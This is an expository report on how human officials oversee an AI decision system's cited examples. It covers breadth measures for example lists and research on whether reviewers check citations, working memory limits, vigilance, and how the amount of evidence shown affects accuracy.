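Part of the gap in the last row arises because the proof is crude, but lists with the same entropy number can also need very different numbers of examples to reach 90% coverage. Suppose one example has a weight of 0.89 and 12,700 others share the remaining 0.11 equally. The entropy number is 4.0, the same as for list A, but 90% coverage takes 1,156 examples.

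### Coverage number and effective complexity

The coverage number can change abruptly with the chosen share, as the last example shows. In that list, one example covers 89%, but reaching 90% takes another 1,155. The list would look hopeless if a report gave only the coverage number for 90%, and trivial if it gave only the one for 85%. A report can avoid this problem by giving the share covered by several different numbers of examples. For the hospital claim, the top one, three and seven files cover 40%, 70% and 93%.

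The right share also depends on the purpose of the check. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure with a different aim, effective complexity, which they developed for features. It ranks the features by the size of their attribution scores, then finds the smallest k for which the expected prediction error stays below a chosen tolerance when the top k features keep their actual values and the others vary. Unlike the coverage number, it requires access to the model, because it depends on how the prediction changes when the remaining features vary.

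For explanations that consist of examples, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure simplicity by the number of examples rather than by effective complexity, so list B would score 51 and list A would score 4. But effective complexity is easy to extend to a system that decides by a weighted vote. Suppose all the examples are refusals and the system recommends refusal only if refusals hold more than half of the weight. The outcomes of the top k claims are held fixed, and each of the others can be a refusal or a grant with equal probability. The measure is then the smallest k for which the chance of losing the majority is below 1%.

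In list B, fixing one claim is enough, because refusals would fall to half of the weight only if all fifty other claims became grants. List C takes two, because with only the first claim fixed, the other four would all be grants one time in sixteen. List A takes three, because two claims hold only half of the weight.

| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage number for 90% | 4 | 41 | 4 |
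| Claims needed to settle the vote | 3 | 1 | 2 |

List B is by far the broadest on the first measure and the narrowest on the second. An officer who wants to see nearly all the grounds for a refusal has to open 41 files, but one who only wants to know whether the vote is secure can concentrate on a single file. The refusal is almost safe if that file is sound, but loses half its support if the file is a wrongly refused claim.

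This result holds only if the fifty small claims vary independently. If they might all share one mistake, the officer would have to check a second claim to establish a majority that doesn't depend on the rest.

### Complexity scores and sparsity

Researchers who evaluate AI explanations often use one of these measures under another name. Subhash, Chen and colleagues surveyed mathematical definitions of good explanations in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) and found two common measures of complexity for feature scores. One is effective complexity. The other is the entropy of the shares obtained by dividing each score's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura's *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). This second measure is therefore the logarithm of the entropy number.

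The logarithm makes differences look smaller. List B's complexity of 2.65 is about twice list A's 1.39, but its entropy number is three and a half times as large. Averages are also harder to interpret. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same entropy measure for explanations of language models and averages the complexity scores across inputs. If half of a system's decisions have an entropy number of 2 and the other half have one of 50, the average entropy corresponds to 10, even though no decision has close to ten effective examples.

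Combining explanations can also spread the credit over more features. In a two-feature example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method assigns scores of −1 and 0 and another assigns 0 and 1. Each explanation has a complexity of 0, which corresponds to one effective feature. Their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has the highest complexity possible for two features. If two attribution methods each credit a different past claim with the whole decision, averaging their weights likewise gives the officer two claims to read. Bhatt and colleagues designed ways to combine explanations so that the result is no more complex than any of the originals. This saves reading time but does not show which method credited the right claim.

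Subhash and colleagues say the entropy measure is convenient to compute but caution that it may not match how people think about complexity. It treats fifty short, familiar claims the same as fifty long, puzzling ones.

Other studies report sparsity, which is roughly the opposite of breadth. One common sparsity measure is the L2 norm of the scores, the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Turning the fraction upside down and squaring it gives the inverse Simpson number:

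(L1 / L2)² = 1 / Σ p_i²

A reader can use this to convert published figures. An L2/L1 ratio of 0.5, for example, corresponds to four effective examples.

Not every study reports figures that a reader can convert to counts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of feature explanations with 37 analysts, measures sparsity, among other things. Before combining results across datasets and models, it replaces the sparsity values with rankings of the explanation methods. The combined results can show which method tends to give shorter explanations, but not how many features an explanation contains.

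### The Gini index

The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, is harder to convert into a number of examples. It ranges from 0, for equal weights, to almost 1, and lists A, B and C score 0, 0.48 and 0.43. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria and found that only the Gini index met them all.

Two of those criteria make the Gini index a poor guide to a reviewer's workload. The cloning criterion requires that a measure stay the same when the whole population is duplicated. Four equally weighted examples and 400 equally weighted examples therefore both have a Gini index of 0, though the second list takes a hundred times as long to read. The criterion conflicts with Martino and Elvira's fifth condition, under which duplicating the list doubles the count. Both requirements are sensible for their own purposes, but an overseer needs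 to know how many examples there are to check, and the Gini index measures only how unevenly weight is spread among them.

The other criterion, which Hurley and Rickard call "Babies", requires sparsity to increase when members with no wealth are added. Adding four examples with zero weight to list A raises its Gini index from 0 to 0.5, and adding 96 instead raises it to 0.96, but the officer still has the same four files to read. For the same reason, a value near 1 among the Gini coefficients that Dagli and colleagues reported for influence scores may partly reflect the large number of training items with no measured influence.

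Martino and Elvira turn the Gini index, G, into a count by multiplying 1 − G by the number of examples. The count is 4 for list A, 26.5 for list B and 2.9 for list C. It meets all five of their conditions, and adding examples with zero weight doesn't change it. A Gini index of 0.99 corresponds to 50 effective examples out of 5,000 training items, but 2,500 out of 250,000, so readers can't convert a published Gini index without knowing the total number of items.

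The Gini count equals twice the weighted average rank, minus 1, where the heaviest example has rank 1, the next has rank 2 and so on. This makes it sensitive to a long tail, because examples far down the list have high ranks. It also gives a usable upper limit on the coverage number. If the top k examples leave more than 10% of the weight uncovered, that weight belongs to examples with ranks of at least k + 1, which raises the average rank. Therefore, 90% coverage takes at most 5 × (Gini count − 1) examples, rounded up. For list B, the limit is 128 examples, compared with 320 billion from the entropy number.

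For short lists, the plain count, when available, gives a tighter limit than the Gini count. The Gini count is more useful for long lists with very light tails. For the list with one weight of 0.89 and 12,700 small ones, the plain count limits the coverage number to 11,431 and the Gini count limits it to 6,986. The true figure is 1,156, so neither limit can replace the full list.

### Near-duplicates

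All these measures use only the weights. Martino and Elvira note that this loses information in Monte Carlo sampling, where two samples with the same weights may be nearly identical or far apart. The same problem arises with cited examples. If five claims have weights of 0.2 each, every Hill number is 5, even if the five files are copies of one case. An officer who recognised the copies could check them almost as quickly as one file, but together they would be only one piece of evidence.

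Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold generalised the Hill numbers in 2012 to take account of similarity. Their measure requires a similarity score, Z_ij, for each pair of examples, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. For each example, it adds up the weights of all the examples on the list, multiplied by their similarity to that one. The total is high for an example that closely resembles much of the rest of the list. At order 2, the effective number is:

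D_2 = 1 / Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j Z_ij

*How to partition diversity* (2014) interprets the result as the effective number of distinct types. If all the examples are completely different, it equals the ordinary inverse Simpson number. For five copies of one claim, it equals 1. If two of the four claims in list A are copies of each other, it equals 2.7, the same as for three different claims with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An office can merge exact duplicates, add up their weights and use the ordinary measures.

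Partial similarity is harder because somebody has to decide how to measure it. Liu and colleagues calculated the similarity between landmarks in Vienna by counting the links between them in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and dividing 1 by the number of links plus 1. St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche, both churches, are three links apart, so their similarity is 0.25. Each is four links from the State Opera, which gives a similarity of 0.2. Few visitors would confuse the three landmarks, but with equal weights they count as only 2.1 at order 2.

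Small similarities like these have a large effect on long lists. If every pair of examples has a similarity of 0.2, the number cannot exceed 5 however many examples there are. Fifty equally weighted claims would count as 4.6. Claims for the same benefit share much of their wording, so a text-based similarity score could easily exceed 0.2 for largely unrelated claims. The officer would then see a reassuringly low number for a list of fifty separate cases.

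The Vendi score instead arranges the similarities in a matrix, scales them by the weights and applies an entropy measure to the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how much of the list lies in independent directions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends it to other orders, as Hill did for ordinary counts. At order 2, the result is the same as Leinster and Cobbold's with each similarity squared, so a similarity of 0.2 counts as 0.04. The fifty claims would then count as 16.9 instead of 4.6. Two similarity-based numbers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula and similarity score.

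Near-duplicates can also fill the top of a list. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that many attribution methods score each training item separately and then pick the highest-scoring ones. If one item scores highly, its near-copies usually do too. Tailor and colleagues instead score a whole set of items by how much more uncertain the prediction would be if the set were missing from the training data.

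Finding the best set directly would take too much computation, so the method approximates it by adding one item at a time. Each step adds the item that most reduces the uncertainty left by the earlier choices. A near-copy of an item already in the set usually removes little further uncertainty, so a different item is more likely to be chosen. The approximation works best when the method assumes very noisy data. Under that assumption, the main term in its formula is again a simple sum over items, so only the smaller terms penalize duplicates.

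More varied examples can also be a worse match for the class they are meant to explain. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared three methods for choosing example images to explain a classifier of handwritten digits. ProtoDash chose the most varied examples, but the model's output on them matched the explained class least well. K-medoids had the best match and the least variety. Its examples of the digit 4 all suggested that an open top was essential, while another method showed that the model also accepted a 4 with a closed top.

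A measure based on text similarity can misjudge how much evidence a set of past decisions provides. Two benefit claims may be identical except that one claimant had savings just above the limit and was refused, while the other had savings just below it and was paid. The measure would treat them as near-copies, although the pair would help the officer more than almost any other two files. It would also count ten refusals with quite different facts as close to ten pieces of evidence, even if they all rested on the same misreading of the savings rule.

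## Whether reviewers look at cited material, and what limits them when they do

Every measure of breadth counts the examples on a list, whether or not anybody reads them. The ten claims behind the hospital recommendation have an inverse Simpson number of 4.4, but an officer who accepts the refusal without opening a file has checked none of them. Most evidence on how often people look at cited material comes from users of chatbots and search engines, and from academics who review each other's papers, so it applies only indirectly to an official who opens past cases.

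### How often people look at an AI's sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had online participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some of them got answers with one or five numbered citations, and could see a source's web address by hovering over its number. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had students use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The researchers did not mention the references to them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used browsing records from March 2025 to study what people did after Google showed them an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the search results.

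| Study | People | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 online participants who saw citations | Moving the mouse over a citation number | 9.8% of 1,976 answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking it | Below 25% for every chatbot; highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% (mouse over) and 12% (click) |
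| Chapekis and colleagues | Panel of 900 US adults | Going straight to one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview |

The rates are hard to compare because the studies counted different actions. The first experiment could count a check even if the participant read none of the source. The browsing study was much stricter. It probably missed some checks because it left out sources after the third and pages that people visited later. But even if it missed four out of five checks, the true rate would be only 5%.

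Many of these searchers had no reason to check anything. A wrong answer about the length of a film, for example, matters little to most people. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for query length, query type and individual habits, but the records can't show that the summaries caused them.

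The students' task was more like oversight because they were supposed to judge accuracy, but they still opened few references. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. This was true even for Qwen, whose references Ouyang and Narechania had rated the least accurate of the nine. However, twelve students are a very small sample. A student could also judge the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, from general knowledge, whereas a benefits officer has to open a stranger's file to know what is in it.

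An average rate also hides large differences between people. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 58% of the participants who saw citations checked none of their ten answers. The other 42% checked an average of 2.3 answers each. If officers differ this much, how carefully a claim is checked will depend heavily on which officer reviews it.

Participants with five citations were more likely to check than those with one. A longer list might lead people to check more, but with five citation numbers on the screen, the mouse is also more likely to pass over one by accident. The researchers counted an answer as checked if a participant looked at even one citation, so the result does not show that people looked at more of the list.

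People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doubt leads people to check. But people may also have become doubtful because of what they found, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose when to check. If doubt comes first, people will check the AI's least convincing answers and miss its plausible mistakes.

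### Sources that do not support the answer

Ding and colleagues gave 87 of the participants random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. The answers showed citations only as numbers, so participants had to move the mouse over them to tell random ones from relevant ones. Even random citations raised trust overall, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The gain disappeared when people checked random citations. They gave these answers an average of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

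A larger experiment found no sign that people noticed bad references. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults the same nine answers from Google's AI, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. One group of 785 also got clickable references. For seven of the questions, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer with one good link replaced by a broken or irrelevant one, and each participant saw three of these altered answers.

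Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a good reference with a bad one lowered it by 0.02 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Participants spent longest on the first answer they saw, but a bad reference did not detectably reduce their trust in that answer either.

The experiment does not show how many people opened a link, because Li and Aral recorded every click on the page, including those on the rating scales. Some participants may have opened only working links, or found a dead one and considered it unimportant. But references added only about six seconds to the average time per question, which leaves little time for reading.

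Two of the nine answers contained errors introduced by Google's AI. One said that health authorities recommend a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Another, on how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Both sources were real, and anyone who read them carefully could have found the errors. An officer faces the same risk if the system misreports a genuine claim.

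Participants in this experiment received a flat $2.40 and faced no consequences for trusting a wrong answer, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how often an officer would open a file before signing a decision. The effect of unread citations on trust is more worrying because it could also influence a conscientious officer deciding which recommendations need a closer look, though neither experiment tested this.

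### Peer reviewers and authors

Academics who review conference papers are closer to the officer. They know the field, and organisers ask them to judge whether the work is sound. They have less to lose than an official, since they are usually unpaid and anonymous, and few people will trace a missed error back to them.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a reference in a submission was fake. Of the 94 researchers who gave valid responses, 41.5% copied reference entries into their own papers without checking them. Among 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited papers that an AI suggested without reading them. Although 86.7% claimed to verify citations, people tend to overstate their diligence, so checking may be less common than respondents reported.

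Part of the explanation is that reviewers think checking is somebody else's job. More than nine in ten of the researchers held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations, and only 3% named reviewers. An officer could likewise assume that the supplier of the AI system has made sure its citations are right. If the supplier relies on the officer to catch mistakes, nobody checks the citations.

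For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more about how they check whether a cited paper supports a claim. Reviewers choose which citations to check, mostly by how much the paper's argument depends on them. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which three to five really mattered. Survey respondents reported checking citations for methods and comparisons more widely than those for historical background.

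This resembles an officer who opens the most heavily weighted claims first, but the reviewers judged for themselves what was important. The system ranks the officer's claims, and the top ones may not be the ones the case for refusal depends on.

The survey also asked what makes checking difficult:

| Obstacle | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the exact passage | 63.1% |
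| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar field | 43.3% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40.4% |
| Unclear why the author cited it | 36.9% |

A shorter list would save time and effort but do little about most of the other obstacles. If the system cites three claims instead of ten, the officer still has to find the relevant page in each file and work out why the system chose that claim. Three sixty-page files may be harder to check than ten marked passages.

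Reviewers who knew their conference's guidelines better reported checking citations more widely. But of the 188 who consulted guidelines, only 14 had seen detailed instructions on checking citations, and 95 had seen none. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers neglect the task partly because nobody has told them it is their job. Clearer instructions might help, but the survey can't establish this, because careful reviewers may be more likely both to read guidelines and to check citations.

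In this survey, reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy also reported checking more of them, the reverse of what Ding and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because the survey compares people, while Ding and colleagues mostly compare answers. Someone who generally values citations may check many of them and still pick the ones that look doubtful. Fang and colleagues also raise the possibility that reviewers who lose faith in citations will stop checking them.

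These are also self-reports. About 6,450 invitations produced 226 completed surveys (3.5%), and people interested in citations were probably more likely to reply.

When few people go back to a source, mistakes about it can last for decades. Fang and colleagues recall a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Other authors cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive in general. A 2017 study found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter was authentic and easy to find, and its limits were plain to anyone who read it.

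A reviewer who checks every reference will seldom find a fake one. Xu and colleagues ran software over 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers, then checked the 2,530 suspicious ones by hand, which took 16 people about a month. They found about 740 invalid references, or about one in 3,000, spread over roughly one paper in 93. The software compared only titles, so these figures leave out cited papers that exist but do not support the claim they are cited for. Reviewers have had little experience with fake references, which may be why so few had ever suspected one.

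### Comparing cases from memory

An officer who does open the files has to keep some of their contents in working memory, which holds information for short periods while a person uses it. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put the usual limit of working memory at three or four items or chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one, such as the letters I, B and M remembered as a company's name.

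A common way to measure the limit is to show somebody a set of coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then show the set again and ask whether one marked square has changed colour. If the person remembers k of N squares, the chance that the marked square is one of them is k/N, and otherwise the person guesses. The share of changes detected (hits) and the share of unchanged squares correctly recognised (correct rejections) then give an estimate of k:

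k = N × (hits + correct rejections − 1)

Someone who sees eight squares, detects 70% of the changes and recognises 80% of the unchanged squares has an estimated capacity of 8 × (0.7 + 0.8 − 1), or 4 squares. Guessing cancels out of the formula, because someone who tends to guess "changed" detects more changes but recognises fewer unchanged squares by the same amount.

Estimates of working memory capacity depend on the task. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) describes a dispute between Nelson Cowan, who argues for about four units, and Juan Pascual-Leone, who argues for as many as seven. Cowan objected that the tasks behind the higher figure let people look for several seconds, long enough to rehearse or group what they saw. When Morra and colleagues showed coloured squares for five seconds instead of 0.12 seconds, the average estimate rose.

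Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan counted only the things remembered and ignored the attention needed for the procedure. Morra and colleagues found some support for this too. A task in which people responded to several features of a figure gave an estimate one unit higher than the brief test with squares. They concluded that both tasks measure the same capacity, but that the procedure for comparing squares takes up one unit of it. An officer who has to keep an unfamiliar savings rule in mind may likewise have less capacity left for the facts of the claims.

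How much people can recall also depends on the type of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) reviews studies in which people could recall about 7.7 digits but only 3.4 nonsense syllables, and four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. A benefit claim is far more complicated than a shaded cube. If an officer cares about the claimant's savings, the distance to the hospital, the length of the stay and the outcome, ten claims contain forty relevant facts.

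Training helps because it creates larger chunks. An experienced officer may remember a whole claim as "refused for savings", while a new colleague must remember an amount, a limit and a result. But experience does not seem to remove the limit on the number of chunks. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe earlier experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or familiar pairs.

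Similar items are also easy to mix up. People who memorise several groups of digits sometimes move a digit from one group to the same position in another. Ten refusals of the same benefit are similar because the system chose them for their resemblance to the new claim. An officer might well remember that one claimant had savings just above the limit but attach that fact to the wrong claim.

An officer can check more than four examples by reading one file at a time, deciding whether it supports the refusal and writing that down. The officer then has to remember only the new claim, the rule and the current file, so the tenth file is no harder to remember than the first, though it still takes time to check.

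The limit matters more when the officer has to consider several files together. To find which of ten claims is closest to the new one, the officer has to compare them on several facts. Spotting a mistake that all ten refusals share also requires comparing them, because an officer who judges each one separately may never ask why they agree.

A table with one row per claim would let the officer do most of this work on paper instead of in memory. One of the lay people whom Jin and colleagues interviewed asked for such a table. If it had a column for the reason for each refusal, the officer could quickly see that all ten claimants failed the same test, and look up the rule. The limits of working memory are therefore a better argument for good notes than for any particular maximum number of examples. The experiments used squares, digits and words, and no measurement with case files supports a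 limit of three, four or seven.

### Information and confidence

Reading more examples can also make people more confident in a decision without improving it. The best-known demonstration is Paul Slovic's *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy* (1973), a study of eight experienced horse-race handicappers. Each handicapper ranked 88 facts about horses and their past performance by usefulness, then predicted the results of past races four times, first with their 5 highest-ranked facts and then with 10, 20 and 40.

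The eight participants were about as accurate on average with 40 facts as with 5, but their confidence rose steadily as they received more. They were specialists who had chosen the facts themselves, so neither inexperience nor a badly chosen list explains the result. However, the sample was small, and some participants became more accurate with more facts while others became less accurate.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found a similar pattern in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, in which people predicted the results of American college football games from growing sets of statistics. Confidence increased more than accuracy in all three studies. They concluded that people don't account for their limited ability to use additional information.

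The handicappers' lists are ordered like cited examples sorted by weight, with the most useful items first. An officer who has read the three most heavily weighted refusals might therefore read seven more and feel much surer, even if those seven add almost nothing. The danger is greatest when the later files contain the same mistake as the earlier ones.

The comparison is limited because a file can settle a point, for instance by showing that an earlier refusal was overturned on appeal, while a statistic about a horse can only make a result somewhat more or less likely. If such a ruling is in the seventh file, an officer has to open that file to learn of it, however confident they are in the first six. Extra files are more likely to help an officer who looks for faults in each one than an officer who reads them for a general impression.

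In these studies, people gained confidence from information they had read. In the chatbot experiment, participants left most citations unread, and their trust was no higher with five citations than with one. A long list may therefore have little effect on an officer unless they work through it.

### Long watches and rare errors

An officer reviews many claims over hours and weeks. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of their watches. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports his experiments, in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour, and about a quarter in each half-hour after that.

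The speed of the decline may not apply to officers, because reviewing claims is less monotonous than watching a pointer and officers can pause when they like, which Mackworth's volunteers could not. But when nearly all claims are sound, officers, like the volunteers, must stay alert for an event that rarely happens.

People miss rare items even when they are not tired, because those who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

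The effect also appears outside the laboratory, among trained professionals whose mistakes matter. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

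This is the strongest reason to expect that training and responsibility will not fully protect an officer. The radiologists knew that a patient's life could depend on their reading, and the images were the same in both settings. The evidence is indirect, because spotting a tumour in an image takes different skills from noticing that an earlier refusal was wrong. An officer who compares each file with a written rule, point by point, may be less affected than one who scans for anything unusual.

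If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that officers miss errors at the same rates as the radiologists. Out of 1,000 recommendations, an AI that is wrong half the time makes 500 errors, of which the officers miss 60. An AI that is wrong once in a hundred makes 10 errors, of which they miss 3. Far fewer people are wrongly refused in the second case, but each mistake is more than twice as likely to go unnoticed.

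## How speed and accuracy change with the amount shown

How many files an officer reads depends partly on how many the AI system cites. Researchers have tested how people's speed and accuracy change with the amount of material shown alongside an AI's output. Most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the kind of material or how the system selected it, and none varied only the number of cited examples.

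### More rules, concepts or advisers

The earliest of these experiments, which used written rules, was reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 600 people online and told them that a machine learning system had learned what various aliens liked to eat. Each participant read a description of an alien's situation, a set of rules and a recommended meal, then judged whether the meal followed from the rules. Under one set of rules, an alien was sad on rainy weekends, and a sad alien wanted either vegetables and candy or spices. The experiment used aliens so that participants couldn't answer from experience. A second version replaced the meals with medicines.

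The rules took up 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the time for a correct answer in the meal version and 3.3 seconds in the medicine version. A separate test varied the number of new concepts, which are terms that one rule defines and another uses, such as "sad" in the example. Each new concept added 8.4 seconds with meals and 4.6 seconds with medicines.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with 900 recruits and added two tasks: predicting the recommendation and working out whether a change in the situation would affect it. An extra line added only about 1 second, while a new concept added about 6. Readers could skip lines that did not apply to the alien, but they had to work through every new concept to answer. An officer may similarly need little time to check a fourth refusal under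 the savings rule, but much more to check one under a rule the officer has never used.

Both teams concluded that the length of an explanation had little effect on accuracy, but the evidence is stronger in the later paper, by Lage and colleagues. Narayanan and colleagues report weights of −0.012 and −0.017 per extra line and describe them as logistic regression coefficients. With 73 people answering 12 questions each, a logistic coefficient as small as −0.017 could not have been as statistically significant as the paper reports. The figures are probably changes in probability, which would mean that accuracy fell by 9 to 14 percentage points between the shortest rules and the longest. Lage and colleagues' estimates for length were slightly positive and not statistically significant.

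Lage and colleagues also suggest why they may have missed an effect. They told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could protect their accuracy by taking longer. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. An officer with ten minutes cannot keep taking longer, so showing more might cause errors instead of delay, but neither experiment tested this.

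In one earlier study that Narayanan and colleagues review, people found it harder to predict a house-price model's output accurately when the explanation was longer. In another, on decision support for doctors, very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that people missed more as a list of concepts grew. The 125 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of places such as bedrooms and kitchens. Three groups were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and marked the ones they could see in each photograph. Each concept had a weight for each of four types of place, and the type with the highest total was the prediction. A fourth group saw ten example images instead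 of concepts.

| Shown | Median time per photograph | Share of visible concepts marked | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

Participants spent 1.4 seconds on each concept when shown 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when shown 8, and they overlooked more. Their predictions hardly changed, perhaps because the concepts they did mark made up for those they missed. Individual scores also varied widely, so a real difference could easily go undetected with groups of about 30 people.

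Participants then chose their preferred size from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often explanations of each size matched the model's predictions. Of their choices, 82% were for 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% were for 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit rests mainly on preferences, since nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts, and the share that people marked had already dropped by 11 points at 16. It also applies to single words that people look for in a photograph, and checking 32 benefit files would be a very different task.

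In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about incomes, reoffending and dating, first alone and then after seeing the predictions of one, three or five AIs. They were right 64% of the time on their own. On incomes, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On dating, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs brought no further benefit on either task, and the number of AIs had no consistent effect on how much people relied on them.

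The ten refusals behind the hospital recommendation could affect an officer somewhat like ten advisers who all vote the same way. But reading an adviser's prediction takes only a moment, while checking a refusal means opening its file. A levelling-off at three advisers is therefore weak evidence about how many files an officer can use.

Participants in these experiments did not use evidence to check whether an AI's decision was right. The alien experiments came closest, but a participant there could correctly approve a bad recommendation if it followed from bad rules.

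### Three passages or the whole document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ran an experiment much closer to an officer's work. They gave 162 US adults three news articles about protecting threatened animals, with five answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from each. The answers covered the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% were plausible but false answers that the researchers had instructed a model to write. For example, one study used motion-activated cameras, but the false answer was drones with thermal cameras. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

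One group of 54 could search and scroll through the whole article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and the AI's answer. A third saw an AI-written explanation. The researchers had instructed the AI that wrote it to justify the answer, but it sometimes argued against false answers.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
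| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. On wrong answers alone, however, the group with AI explanations did significantly worse than each of the others. Irons and colleagues give the sizes of these differences only in a chart, but they can be worked out from the published averages. If 70% of answers are right, *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *r* is the share of wrong answers that they reject, then:

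accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3r

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − r)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(2*r* − 1). For the AI explanations, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5%, or −5.7 points, so *r* is about 41%. This result is approximate because the 30% error rate is an average.

Readers of the AI explanations caught about two in five false answers, while readers of the three passages caught about four in five. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, so asking people how sure they felt would not have identified the weakest group.

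People shown three passages from the article accepted fewer wrong answers than people shown the whole article (19% compared with 26%), but they also accepted fewer right ones (84% compared with 91%). In both groups, the acceptance rate was 65 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The passages seem to have made people more suspicious without making them better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People with the passages also took 13 seconds less per answer, a reduction of more than a quarter.

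The groups were about equally accurate on the location and the technology, which are single facts. The other answers were lists or summaries that drew on several parts of the article. On these, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They were also more accurate than people with three passages, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

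People given the passages accepted fewer lists and summaries than people given the whole article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages were not enough to confirm it. A reader can confirm from three paragraphs that pine martens threaten a bird, but not that a list of threats is complete.

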